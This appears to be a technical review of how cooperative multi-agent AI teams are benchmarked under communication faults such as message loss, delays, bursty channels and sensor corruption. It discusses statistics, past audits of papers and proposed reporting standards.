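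They also changed the conditions, in a sense, by grading the agents' solutions with stricter tests. In the top 30, this reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied, and tau between the old and new leaderboards was 0.51. Deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random also reversed about eight neighbouring pairs, so the number of reversals does not show an effect specific to the stricter tests.

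Papers on impaired teams could use the same control by splitting the clean episodes into two random halves, ranking the methods on each and calculating tau between the two rankings. If that tau is only 0.8, then a tau of 0.8 between the clean and impaired rankings is no evidence that impairment changes the ranking.

When the data are insufficient to rank the agents, Dong and colleagues recommend sorting them into tiers of agents that can't be distinguished on the benchmark. The top agent leads the first tier. Going down the ranking, each agent that is significantly worse than the current leader starts a new tier and becomes its leader. A leader has the highest observed score partly through luck, so they test all pairs at once. They shuffle the agents' labels within each task many times and record the largest standardised gap between any two agents each time. An observed gap counts as significant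 only if it is large compared with these recorded gaps. In simulations with ten equally good agents, this method produced a false split 3–6% of the time, compared with 11–24% for Holm's correction applied only to the comparisons made on the way down.

Tiers describe the results of the equal-bandwidth test more accurately than tau does. With no loss, the full message, the half-length messages and silence are in three separate tiers. At 80% loss, the full and half-length messages share the top tier, with silence below them. This shows that the half-length messages have caught up, without requiring a decision about whether a difference of five waypoints puts them ahead.

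A finer score can sometimes separate methods within a tier without any more runs. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the top ten models form three tiers by contest score but only one when each result is counted as above or below the median human. Win rates also lose detail, because an easy win and a narrow one count the same. In a clean StarCraft test where every method wins 97% of its battles, recording the number of units left alive might separate the methods. A finer score doesn't always help, though. On another benchmark, a continuous score separated the models less well than pass or fail.

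Two methods that share a tier may not be equally good. With 30 episodes almost all methods share a tier, so an author could make a new method look as good as an old one by testing less. To claim that two methods perform equally well under an impairment, the author has to name the largest difference that wouldn't matter, say 2 points, and show that the whole interval for the gap lies within that distance of zero.

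## Which impairments should be tested, at what severity, and how many?

Bansal and Gangwani propose that papers report the normalised performance drop (NPD) under at least three impairments: message loss at 20% and 50%, latency at 100 and 300 milliseconds, and a third that each paper's authors choose to suit their task.

Their own perception task shows how much that last choice matters. Message loss and latency both have an NPD of 0% there. A paper that also tested low bandwidth or unsynchronised clocks would get another 0% and could report a team that seems unaffected by impairments. A paper that instead added stale memory or conflicting evidence would get 85.4%. Both papers would meet the proposed standard. Researchers could choose bandwidth in good faith, because perception messages are large and bandwidth is an obvious concern.

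A safer rule is to test one impairment from each of the three groups described at the start (delivery, timing and content). AgentComm-Bench allows six selections, because it has three delivery faults, two timing faults and one content fault. All six reveal the collapse in perception because they all include conflicting evidence. However, half of them miss stale memory, which does by far the most damage in the search task, because they use unsynchronised clocks as the timing fault instead.

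Nobody seems to have derived the number three. Bansal and Gangwani give no argument for it, and Du and colleagues, who test 14 corruptions in RCP-Bench, say only that a complete list is impossible and that theirs is a practical selection. As a rough calculation, suppose an author picks three of the six impairments in AgentComm-Bench at random. The chance of missing both of the faults that ruin perception is 20%, and a fourth pick would lower it to 7%. The chance of missing the single worst fault in search is 50%. Three impairments are therefore a fair test for a weakness that more than one impairment exposes, but a poor test for a weakness that only one exposes.

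### What three of 14 corruptions would have shown

RCP-Bench is large enough to test this on trained networks. Du and colleagues corrupted the camera images in three driving datasets. The corruptions cover lighting, weather, blur, noise, reduced colour, failed cameras and images from the wrong moment, each at five levels of severity.

On the simulated dataset OPV2V, with every vehicle affected, the seven models that share features lose between 57% and 64% of their clean average precision, averaged over all 14 corruptions. A car without partners loses 63%. These figures use a loose overlap threshold of 0.3. (Du and colleagues call the loss "relative corruption error", but it is the NPD formula. They also tested late fusion, but its published losses under 13 of the corruptions are identical at two different thresholds, which looks like a copying error, so the comparison below leaves it out.)

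The table compares two selections of three corruptions with the full set.

| Average precision under | V2X-ViT | V2VNet | F-Cooper | Single car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 73.2 | 68.7 | 51.4 | 49.4 |
| Brightness, fog, reduced colour | 44.4 | 43.8 | 21.1 | 26.2 |
| Darkness, frost, Gaussian noise | 17.5 | 8.1 | 15.5 | 9.7 |
| All 14 corruptions | 31.2 | 24.9 | 21.3 | 18.2 |

V2VNet ranks second of the seven models with the first selection. With the second it ranks last and does worse than a car with no partners. Over all 14 it ranks fifth. Each selection contains one lighting fault, one weather fault and one image-quality fault, so requiring one fault from each group wouldn't have prevented this. The two selections are extreme and were picked with the results in view, but an author can do the same. Choosing the list before running the tests removes the temptation to do so.

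Adding conditions helps only if they affect the models differently. The benchmark has three kinds of image noise (Gaussian, impulse and shot), and each of the seven models' scores vary by at most about two points across them. A paper that tested only those three would cover three impairments but provide little more information than a paper that tested one.

### Severities from real links

The best severities come from measuring the network that the team will use, but few studies have done this. Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) describe *CooperScene* as the first real-world dataset to record radio performance alongside the sensor data of several vehicles. They used three cars and a roadside unit with commercial radios based on C-V2X, a cellular standard for vehicles. In one experiment, the cars sent only a few laser points for each object to fit the data within the channel's capacity. The radios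 still lost about 38% of packets, and latency averaged about 31 milliseconds.

An older field test gives a better idea of how delays vary. In *Connected Vehicle Application Development Platform (CVDeP) for Edge-centric Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), five vehicles sent traffic data to a roadside unit over an earlier type of radio. The delay averaged 69 milliseconds and ranged from 6 to 267. An emulator running the same application averaged 65 milliseconds, but its maximum was only 115, so an experimenter who relied on the emulator would have set the worst case far too low.

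Simulations can also show lower packet loss. *Cross-Layer Performance Evaluation of C-V2X* (2024) simulates 120 vehicles, and about 85% of them receive more than 90% of their packets.

For short messages between cars, the severities that Bansal and Gangwani propose fit these figures well. Their loss rates of 20% and 50% lie on either side of the measured 38%, and their delays of 100 and 300 milliseconds are slightly above the field test's average and maximum, respectively. There is less evidence for the severities they propose for robots. They cite a paper on channel access for control systems to support their range of 5–30% loss, and they cite nothing for their range of delays. Tests should be more severe for harsher places, such as underwater, underground and disaster sites. Hu and colleagues concentrate on losses of 60% to over 90% for these sites, counting only messages still missing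 after any retransmission.

### Packets, messages and queues

A packet loss rate and a message loss rate can be very different. AgentComm-Bench deletes whole messages, and Hu and colleagues assume that each message fits into one packet. The smallest messages in Wu and colleagues' comparison are 59.5 kilobytes, which the radio splits into 29 packets of up to 2,100 bytes. If the channel loses 5% of packets independently and none are resent, the whole message arrives only about 23% of the time (0.95²⁹). At 38% loss, it arrives about once in a million attempts. Real systems can resend the missing packets, which causes delay instead of loss. A figure such as "20% loss" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies whether it refers to packets or messages.

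Message size also affects delay. Wu and colleagues calculated how long each method's data would take to cross their radio link, then scored the methods with data arriving that late. With three partners and an overlap threshold of 0.5, they got these results:

| Method | Data per frame | Time to send | Average precision, unlimited network | Average precision, real link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 0.73 | 0.61 |
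| ERMVP | 1.04 MB | 5.2 s | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| V2VAM | 1.27 MB | 11.3 s | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| V2X-ViT | 1.01 MB | 10.0 s | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| CoBEVT | 1.50 MB | 12.4 s | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| V2VNet | 30.0 MB | 107 s | 0.75 | 0.23 |

CoSDH ranks last on an unlimited network but first on the real link. V2VNet ends up scoring about the same as a single car, which scores between 0.22 and 0.24 with the better of two detectors. A test that delays every method by 300 milliseconds would hide this difference and favour the methods that send the most data. For large messages, it makes more sense to fix the channel's capacity and let the amount of data each method sends determine its delay.

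### Delays that vary

A fixed delay also leaves out the variation between messages. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, draw a new delay of one to five decision steps for every message. The chance of a delay of *d* steps is proportional to

Φ((*d* + 0.5 − *μ*)/*σ*) − Φ((*d* − 0.5 − *μ*)/*σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *μ* is the centre of the curve and *σ* its spread. Four pairs of values for *μ* and *σ* give four levels of difficulty, which work out as follows:

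| Level | *μ*, *σ* | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1, 1 | 55% | 35% | 9% | 1% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Medium | 2, 0.8 | 24% | 48% | 24% | 3% | 0% | 2.1 |
| Hard | 3, 0.7 | 2% | 22% | 53% | 22% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Super-hard | 4, 0.7 | 0% | 2% | 23% | 53% | 23% | 4.0 |

Random delays do something that a fixed delay can't. Newer messages can overtake older ones, and at some steps nothing arrives. If a teammate sends a message at every step, about a quarter of the steps bring nothing from that teammate, even at the easy level, although the channel never loses a message. (At the easy level, the chance is 0.45 × 0.65 × 0.91 × 0.99 = 26%.)

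Measuring delay in steps suits a simulator but makes papers hard to compare. Bansal and Gangwani equate 500 milliseconds with 10 to 15 steps, so 100 milliseconds is two or three steps in their benchmark, but for a car that processes ten frames per second it is only one step. Reporting both units takes little extra work.

Numbered levels for sensor faults are harder to interpret, since level 3 fog and level 3 noise have no unit in common. Measuring how much each fault changes the images doesn't solve this. Du and colleagues found that the three kinds of noise changed the distribution of pixel values least, yet the seven feature-sharing models lose 75% to 94% of their score under Gaussian noise. They lose only 24% to 36% when the number of colours is reduced, which shifts the distribution more.

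### Losses that come in bursts

The usual test decides the fate of each message separately. On a real link, losses tend to cluster, for example while a truck blocks the signal. Engineers often model this with a Gilbert–Elliott channel, which switches at random between a good state and a bad one. In Bansal and Gangwani's version, the channel loses 2% of messages in the good state and 95% in the bad state. To lose 40% overall, it must be in the bad state for a share *w* of the time, where

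0.95*w* + 0.02(1 − *w*) = 0.40

which gives *w* = 41%. If the channel has a 90% chance of staying in the bad state at each step, a bad spell lasts ten steps on average, a fifth of a navigation episode.

These are the shares of waypoints that teams reach in the navigation task:

| Messages | 40% loss, independent | 40% loss, bursty | 80% loss, independent | 80% loss, bursty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
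| One copy | 55.0% | 58.3% | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| Two copies | 86.1% | 68.3% | 21.9% | 17.5% |

Bursts make little difference to the teams that send one copy, but they remove most of the benefit of a second copy at 40% loss. With independent losses, both copies are lost 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. With bursty losses, if the channel is in the same state for both copies, both are lost 0.95 × 0.95 = 90% of the time during a bad spell and about 37% of the time overall, so the second copy reduces the loss by only three percentage points. The doubled method still leads by ten points, more than that reduction would suggest, so either the channel state sometimes differed between copies or chance played a part.

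Papers should therefore test any defence that relies on repetition under bursty impairments as well as independent ones. Sending the second copy some steps later should also help, though Bansal and Gangwani didn't try it.

Papers should also report how strong the bursts are. Hu and colleagues used a Gilbert–Elliott channel with a correlation of 0.3, which makes the average gap 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43 times as long as with independent losses. At 90% loss, the average gap grows from 10 steps to about 14. Their method performed well, but this is a mild test, since by the same formula a correlation of 0.9 would make the gaps ten times as long.

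### Who is impaired

A fault can affect the receiving car, its partners or all of them. RCP-Bench has six cases. One affects only the receiving car and another affects only its partners. In the other four, all vehicles have the same corruption, different corruptions, mistimed images plus another corruption, or corrupted images from a town the models didn't see in training.

The results for darkened cameras on OPV2V, at an overlap threshold of 0.5, show how much this matters:

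| Model | Nobody | Partners only | Receiving car only | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | 68.4 | 35.7 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| V2X-ViT | 58.6 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 2.7 |
| CoBEVT | 40.5 | 25.4 | 15.0 | 4.8 |
| F-Cooper | 34.9 | 21.4 | 21.8 | 11.5 |
| V2VNet | 46.6 | 18.1 | 6.4 | 0.0 |

Late fusion is by far the best choice when only the receiving car is in the dark, because its partners still send good detections. When every car is in the dark, the cars have almost no detections to share, and late fusion performs worse than F-Cooper, V2X-ViT and CoBEVT.

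A single car with clean cameras scores 35.7, the same as late fusion when the partners' cameras are darkened, because those partners detect almost nothing and their messages neither help nor hurt. The four models that share features all score lower than the single car here, because bad features from the partners spoil good ones. In the next column, cooperation helps every model, since Du and colleagues' figures imply that a lone car with darkened cameras detects almost nothing. So "robust to darkness" can mean at least three different things, and the right one depends on whether the deployment is likely to face a problem that affects every car, such as nightfall, or only one, such as a broken headlight.

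### Several faults at once

Impairments often occur together, as when a crowded channel both loses and delays messages. Their combined effect isn't always the sum of their separate effects. For two unrelated faults, a reasonable first guess is to multiply the shares of performance kept under each one. The boat study by Li, Ye and colleagues happens to fit this well. Early fusion kept 71.2% of its clean score under the largest position errors and 89.4% under a 600-millisecond delay, which gives an estimate of 63.7% for both faults together. The measured figure was 65.7%.

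Other combinations behave differently. When Bansal and Gangwani removed all bandwidth in the navigation task, adding message loss changed nothing, because no messages were left to lose. Hu and colleagues found that a second fault could even help. With their method, Herald, which predicts the content of missing messages, a StarCraft team won 52.5% of its battles at 90% message loss. They then injected forged messages that always arrived but had 10 of the 33 fields wrong. In some of these tests the team won more often than before, even without a filter to reject the forgeries, because so few genuine messages were getting through that a mostly correct message was better than none.

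Testing every combination of six impairments at 11 levels takes 11⁶ = 1,771,561 settings, which is why Bansal and Gangwani leave the full analysis to future work. Testing two impairments at a time takes only 1,815 settings, because six impairments form 15 pairs and each pair has 11 × 11 = 121 combinations. At the benchmark's speed, with five methods, three tasks and 30 episodes per setting, the full grid would take about 65 days on one processor core, while all the pairs would take a little over an hour and a half. Computing time is therefore a weak reason to skip testing pairs on this benchmark.

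Trained perception models and teams of language-model agents cost much more to run, and smaller designs are available for them:

| Design | Settings | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| One impairment at a time, 11 levels | 66 | No combinations |
| Every combination, each impairment on or off | 64 | Only one severity of each |
| Every pair, at none, moderate and severe | 73 | Never more than two at once |
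| Covering design, 11 levels | 121 | Almost always five or six at once |

The on-or-off design is attractive because it measures every interaction between impairments with slightly less testing than usual. Its single severity should be moderate, or most teams will fall to the lowest possible score as soon as two impairments coincide.

A covering design varies all six impairments together so that, for any two impairments, every pair of levels occurs in some run. One way to build it is to number the levels from 0 to 10 and do one run for each pair of levels *a* and *b*. The six severities in that run are *a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*, *a* + 3*b* and *a* + 4*b*, subtracting 11 from each until it is 10 or less. Any two of the severities determine *a* and *b*, so each pair of levels occurs exactly once in the 121 runs. Software testers like such designs because a single crash reveals a bug.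 They suit robustness tests less well, because a low score under six simultaneous faults doesn't show which fault was responsible.

Replaying a recording avoids having to choose which impairments to combine. Wu and colleagues recorded loss, latency and throughput together with the sensor data, so an experimenter can reproduce them as they occurred. But a recording covers only the streets and traffic encountered during recording.

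### The average or the worst case?

A paper that tests many conditions needs to summarise the results. It can report an average, which suits a team that will meet all the conditions about equally often, or the worst case, which suits a team that must never fail badly. Both can mislead. For example, the perception task in AgentComm-Bench has an average NPD of 28.5% across the six impairments, but the drop is 0% for four of them and 85.4% for the other two.

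Du and colleagues' attempt to repair CoBEVT shows what the average and the worst result can leave out. They recalculated the network's normalisation values on the test images and added RCP-Mix, a training method that mixes feature statistics between vehicles. At the looser threshold, average precision over the 14 corruptions rose from 26.4 to 50.6 and the worst result rose from 9.1 to 32.0, but precision under failed cameras fell from 38.4 to 32.0. That drop, which matters to someone whose cameras often fail, is visible only in the full list of results.

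Worst-case scores are also biased downward, because the lowest of several noisy scores is low partly by chance. The bias grows with the number of conditions tested. Suppose a team's true score is 50 in every condition and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The lowest of three measurements will average 47.5, and the lowest of 14 will average 44.9. Authors who test more conditions would therefore report worse results. They can correct this by using half of the episodes to find the worst condition and the other half to score it.

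An untested condition could also be worse than any of the tested ones. Finding the real worst case requires a search, such as training attackers against MARL teams, as Guo and colleagues and Li and colleagues did.

### Impairments kept out of training

If a team trained with 30% message loss, a good score at 30% loss shows that the training worked. It is much weaker evidence of how the team will handle a fault it hasn't trained with, as Lee and colleagues showed with StarCraft teams.

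Severity is the easiest thing to hold out of training. Hu and colleagues trained versions of Herald at 80%, 90% and 95% loss and tested each at rates from 60% to 97.5%. The three versions performed about equally well. All three were trained only on independent losses, so the bursty channel was also held out.

Gao and colleagues trained teams on the easy delays and tested them on the harder ones. In a task where eight agents spread out over eight landmarks, their method's reward fell from −1.70 with easy delays to −1.93 with super-hard ones. A team trained with the same method on the super-hard delays scored −1.89, so training on the tested delays raised the reward by only 0.04. For TGCNet, the strongest competitor on the easy delays, the gain was 0.09. Both differences are well within the variation between training runs. This comparison is useful to copy because it directly measures how much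 of a score comes from training on the test condition.

These results are encouraging, but the new conditions closely resembled the old ones. Gao and colleagues' delays never exceed five steps, and no messages are lost. A different kind of fault is a harder test. Hu and colleagues trained a separate filter to reject each of three kinds of forged message, and tested each filter only on the kind it had trained on. They varied the number of forged messages and hijacked agents, but a real attacker could also use a fourth kind of forgery.

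Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DSRC*, trained their cooperative detector only on clean laser scans, then tested it on scans with fog, snow, interference between sensors and missing beams. They report that it beat earlier methods in both clean and corrupted conditions. None of the corruptions appeared in training, so this is stronger evidence than a test on familiar noise. But Zhang and colleagues knew which corruptions they would test when they designed the method. They reasoned that bad weather leaves fewer laser points on each object, so they trained the network to produce the same features from sparse scans as from dense ones. Ruling out that advantage would require someone else to choose the test after the design is finished.

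## What do papers report now, and what should they report?

Nobody seems to have counted how many papers on cooperative AI test their teams under impairments. Existing audits instead checked whether papers report their ordinary results properly, and many don't. This matters for robustness because a measured drop in score can't be more trustworthy than the score without impairments.

### Two audits of ordinary results

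*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) recorded how 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022 tested their methods. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Many didn't say how often they tested a team during training, or over how many episodes. About 40% of the papers from 2021 had no ablation study, which removes one part of a method to see whether that part matters.

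Papers have reported widely different win rates for the same algorithm, QMIX, on the same task, a StarCraft battle called MMM2. Different software versions and training lengths explained some of the variation, but gaps remained between papers that matched on every detail they mentioned. So an author can't measure a loss of robustness by subtracting their own impaired score from a clean score in someone else's paper, because both scores have to come from the same code.

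The choice of tasks matters just as much. The creators of the StarCraft benchmark published their raw results for four algorithms on 14 battles, and QMIX performed best. Gorsane and colleagues repeated the analysis with only two easy, two medium and two hard battles, a typical selection in the literature. QMIX's lead over an older algorithm, VDN, disappeared, and VDN seemed to learn faster. There are 3,003 ways to pick six battles from 14, and no rule requires authors to pick before seeing the results.

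They proposed a standard protocol in response. Its main defaults are:

- train ten teams per method, each from a different random seed
- test each team on 32 episodes after every 10,000 steps of training
- test the best version found during training on 320 episodes
- give averages with 95% confidence intervals
- publish the raw results and the code

The protocol includes no impairments, but it would still help with impairment tests because most of its recommendations apply to any condition. Under the protocol, researchers save the version of a team with the best ordinary score. They should test that version in every condition instead of picking the best version for each, because Li and colleagues found that robustness keeps changing after the ordinary score has levelled off.

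A year later, *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 papers from April to December 2022. The share of papers stating their number of evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022, although with so few papers that could be chance. A fifth of the new papers didn't report how they combined their results into one score.

They write that the share of papers showing a measure of spread went from 33.8% to 31%, a small change. These are more likely the shares that show none, because the older figure comes from the data in which Gorsane and colleagues found that a third of papers had no such measure.

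Gorsane and colleagues posted the protocol in September 2022, when the experiments for many of those 29 papers were already finished, so it would be unfair to conclude that researchers ignored it. The follow-up shows that the problems were still there, but it can't show whether a published standard changes what researchers do.

### Is a perfect channel really the norm?

Bansal and Gangwani begin their case for a new standard by claiming that researchers test cooperative methods "almost universally" under ideal communication, though they cite no count. The claim is roughly right for trained teams but wrong for cooperative perception.

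The nearest thing to a count for trained teams comes from Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge (2026), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication*. They listed the communication constraints under which 11 methods had been tested:

| Constraint | Methods tested with it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Limited range | 7 |
| Noisy messages | 2 |
| Lost messages | 1 |
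| Limited bandwidth | 1 |

Limited range is mostly a feature of how these methods work, since each agent talks only to its neighbours. If we exclude it, only three of the 11 methods were tested with an imperfect channel, and only MAGEC, a method for robot patrols, was tested with more than one kind of imperfection. The table has no column for late messages. It also covers only one family of methods, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. However, *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly reports that three well-known methods, CommNet, IC3Net and MAGIC, typically assume ideal communication with almost no overhead.

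In perception research, by contrast, many of the driving studies described in earlier sections routinely test position errors, delays or both, and some also test lost data or bad weather. An abstract that uses "almost universally" to describe all of cooperative AI is therefore inaccurate about this literature.

Bansal and Gangwani cover many of the exceptions in their survey of related work, which names about a dozen methods designed for limited bandwidth, lost messages, delays or position errors. They say that each of these works handles a single kind of failure, but that is also too strong. They list mmCooper as a method for handling delays, and its developers tested it under position errors too. *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes an even earlier case, a 2019 method called A3C2. Its developers tested three impairments seven years before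 anyone proposed doing so as a standard. They used lost messages, random noise added to messages, and jumbled messages, where an agent receives the sum of everything its teammates sent and can't tell who sent what.

The same survey also states the complaint more carefully, saying that robust methods *generally* target one type of disruption and remain fragile when several occur together. It recommends benchmarks that cover noise, lost messages, jamming and misleading content in one evaluation.

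Readers cannot currently compare the papers that do test impairments. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) has a thorough design for a team search task, combining message loss of 0, 10 and 30% with delays of 0, 1 and 3 steps, and including a team that sends nothing. Gao and colleagues test eight methods under four levels of random delay, with no losses. Hu and colleagues concentrate on losses above 60%. Each choice is reasonable, but the three papers share almost no conditions. This seems a better argument for a shared standard than the claim that everyone assumes a perfect channel.

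### The five recommendations

Bansal and Gangwani propose that papers on cooperative embodied AI, meaning teams of robots, vehicles and other agents that act in a physical or simulated space, report five things:

1. Performance in the clean condition.
2. The normalised performance drop (NPD) under at least three impairments: message loss at 20% and 50%, latency at 100 and 300 milliseconds, and one impairment specific to the task.
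3. A robustness curve for at least one impairment.
4. Rank stability, if the paper compares three or more methods.
5. Communication load, in bits per step.

Including the clean score is uncontroversial, and it lets a reader recover the impaired score from the NPD as clean × (1 − NPD). The list therefore contains the absolute scores, but readers have to calculate them. It would be better to print the impaired scores and let readers calculate the NPD, because the NPD can easily make a weak team look good.

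The NPD recommendation requires at least five conditions: two severities of loss, two of latency, and a third impairment. Fixing the four loss and latency conditions is the most useful part of the recommendation. If every paper tested 20% and 50% loss, readers could compare how well methods from different papers handle the same fault, at least on the same task. Leaving the choice of the third impairment open is the weak point, as the previous section showed.

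AgentComm-Bench proposes these conditions but has no results for two of them, 20% and 50% message loss. It raises message loss in steps of 8 percentage points, so it tests 16% and 24%, then 48% and 56%. It tests latency at 100 and 300 milliseconds but shows those results only as points on a plot.

Running the robustness curve for message loss from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 would fix this. The curve would still have 11 levels, and it would include the clean score at 0%, two of the required conditions at 20% and 50%, and a no-communication baseline for the same agents at 100%, where no message arrives. A paper that shows only one curve should have to use the impairment that did the most damage in its tests, because authors would otherwise have an incentive to choose the flattest curve.

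Rank stability is the least necessary of the five. Anyone can work it out from a table of absolute scores, and Gao and colleagues' results make a good example. These are the win rates in one StarCraft battle, 1o_2r_vs_4r, averaged over four training runs:

| Method | Easy delays | Super-hard delays |
|---|---|---|
| CDCMA (their own) | 87.5% | 63.3% |
| TGCNet | 63.3% | 49.2% |
| CoDe | 58.6% | 24.2% |
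| SMS | 48.4% | 40.6% |
| G2ANet | 45.3% | 33.6% |
| DACOM | 39.8% | 38.3% |
| T2MAC | 37.5% | 20.3% |
| ATOC | 14.1% | 17.2% |

Four of the 28 pairs change order, so Kendall's tau is 0.71. Three of the four involve CoDe, which drops from third place to sixth, a surprising result because CoDe's designers built it to handle late messages. But Gao and colleagues had to write their own version of CoDe, and the standard deviations across training runs are mostly between 4 and 28 points, so the drop may be weak evidence about the original method. A paper that reported only "tau = 0.71" would omit these details. It would be more useful to recommend that papers report every method's score in every condition, with intervals, and treat the coefficient as optional.

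Papers should report communication load, because otherwise readers can't tell when a method gains robustness by sending more data, as ResilientComm does. Reporting load also shows when a method sends more data than it needs. In the navigation task, Compressed-Comm reaches exactly as many waypoints as Full-Comm but sends 19,200 bits per step instead of 153,600. Following only the other four recommendations would show no difference between the two methods.

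But "bits per step" needs a definition. The loads Bansal and Gangwani report assume that each of the four agents messages the other three, which makes 12 messages per step. In navigation, a coordinator sends each agent its waypoint, which seems to take only four messages. Bansal and Gangwani also report 7 to 10 messages per step for the Event-Triggered method, but in navigation every message meets the trigger condition, so the method should save nothing there. Authors should count what their agents actually sent in each task instead of deriving one figure from the design.

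Two other papers go further than printing the load next to the score. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (2026) combines the size of messages, how often agents send them and how many links they use into a single bandwidth budget. It compares methods at the same budget, which is fairer because it shows what each can do with equal resources. The budget leaves out packet headers, delays, losses and competition for the channel, which the paper lists among its limitations. *The Cost of Consensus* records messages and bytes, and also divides the team's final agreement by the bytes it sent. This ratio is harder to use because it is undefined for a silent team, and a team that sends one tiny message for a tiny benefit can score higher than one that sends more and completes the task.

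There is no sign yet that other papers have adopted the five recommendations, which date from March 2026. *The Cost of Consensus*, from May, covers many of the same topics but uses different severities. Gao and colleagues report no losses, and their main results have no column for zero delay, so readers can't calculate an NPD from them.

### What the list leaves out

The most serious omission from the recommendations is a no-communication baseline. AgentComm-Bench includes one, and its most striking result, that bad messages can be worse than none, depends on it. Gao and colleagues compare eight methods, but none is a team without messages. In the battle above, ATOC wins 14.1% of the time with easy delays, and on a second map it never wins at any delay level. Without the baseline, readers can't tell whether ATOC's agents would have done better without communicating.

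Ideally, a paper would test both a team that trained with messages and then lost them and a team that never had any. Adding the first takes almost no extra work, because it only requires switching off an existing team's messages. But if a paper includes only one of them to support a claim that communication is worthwhile, it should be the team that trained without messages.

The list doesn't mention uncertainty either, so a bare NPD from a single training run would satisfy it. A third of the papers in the 2022 audit gave no measure of uncertainty for their ordinary results, so it seems unwise to rely on authors to add one unprompted. The requirement should cover the number of training runs, the number of episodes, and an uncertainty interval for each drop and each difference between methods.

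Training conditions are missing too. AgentComm-Bench doesn't need them because its agents don't learn, but readers can't interpret a trained team's NPD without them. One extra line per method would be enough to name the impairments used in training and their range.

Bansal and Gangwani's recommendations also omit one kind of result that their own benchmark includes. Besides NPD, curves and rankings, the benchmark lists the ways in which teams fail, such as reporting objects that don't exist after receiving out-of-date data. The omission is minor for robots, but a failed run by a team of language-model agents can look finished, so papers on these teams should at least separate silent failures from visible ones.

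Publishing raw results would make up for many of these gaps. Gorsane and colleagues could test the effect of choosing six battles only because the benchmark's creators had published every run. With the score of each episode in each condition, readers can calculate any drop, interval or ranking, including ones the authors didn't think of. If a journal could enforce only one new rule, requiring these scores would be a good choice.

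### Rules that already exist

General rules for AI research and testing only partly cover how to report robustness. The NeurIPS conference has authors complete a checklist on whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance, and whether they discuss limitations. Its guidance on limitations suggests saying how robust the results are if strong assumptions, such as noiseless settings, fail. The checklist doesn't require an experiment, so an author who assumes a perfect channel could follow this guidance with one sentence.

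ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Its first part is a technical report that gives an overview of methods and sets no requirements. The second part describes how to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network's output stays within certain limits. Under NIST's voluntary risk framework, organisations should show that a system is valid and reliable, and document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which they developed the system.

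None of these gives authors a list of communication faults to test. The protocol from Gorsane and colleagues is more specific about statistics than any of them, and the five recommendations are more specific about impairments. The two cover different things, so they work well together.

### Objections to a requirement

Requiring papers to report several impairment conditions need not demand too much computing, because a reporting standard wouldn't require anyone to train thousands of teams. Li and colleagues' study of trained teams took about 230,000 hours on graphics cards, but they trained 3,060 teams, which comes to about 75 hours per team. AgentComm-Bench runs in three and a half minutes on one processor core.

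The protocol from Gorsane and colleagues gives a better idea of how much computation the extra tests need. For algorithms like QMIX, it sets training at 2 million steps, with 32 test episodes every 10,000 steps, or 6,400 test episodes per team before the final evaluation. Suppose an author then tests the trained team at ten levels of message loss, two of latency and one other impairment, with 320 episodes each. That adds 4,160 episodes, fewer than the 6,400 already run to track progress during training. A baseline trained without messages takes more computation, because it needs its own ten training runs. In a paper that already compares five methods, it would add about a fifth to the total training.

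The objection is much stronger for language-model agents. They usually need no training, so most of the compute goes to testing, and each new condition takes as much as the clean test. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, adding the faulted conditions raised the number of runs from 2,700 to 18,900. It makes sense to require fewer conditions for these teams, or to let authors test on a random subset of tasks fixed in advance.

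Reporting several impairment conditions need not take much space. Gao and colleagues fit eight methods, four tasks and four delay levels into one table, with a standard deviation next to each of the 128 averages. Five impaired conditions for a handful of methods need far less space, and the curves can go in an appendix.

**Some of the conditions would be irrelevant to some systems.** Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues observe that perfect communication with a central controller may be realistic in a warehouse, though not for a fleet of drones. There is therefore little reason to test a warehouse team with 50% message loss. Similarly, a delay of 300 milliseconds makes little difference to language-model agents that take several seconds to write each message.

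Still, papers rarely limit their claims to one warehouse. If a paper presents a general method for teams that communicate, it should test the common conditions, because readers will want to use the method elsewhere. Authors who name a specific deployment may replace those conditions, as long as they support the substitutes with measurements or at least reasons. The fixed severities work best as defaults, with any departures stated in the paper.

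If authors could choose which impairments to test, they would probably choose ones that suit them, though not always on purpose. Gorsane and colleagues showed that a normal-looking selection of battles can erase a real difference, and a selection of impairments can do the same. They propose that the designers of each benchmark specify a compulsory minimum set of tasks. The designers could also specify compulsory impairments, including the one that Bansal and Gangwani leave open. Authors could add others but not remove any. Where a benchmark has no such list, authors can commit to their choice in writing before running the tests, which takes little effort but is hard for readers to check.

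**Researchers would tune their methods to the test.** StarCraft gives grounds for this worry. By 2021, the best reported win rates on most of the popular battles were close to 100%, and Singh and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators later found that teams could win by memorising what to do at each time step. If every paper tests 20% and 50% message loss, researchers will be training methods at exactly those rates within a year or so.

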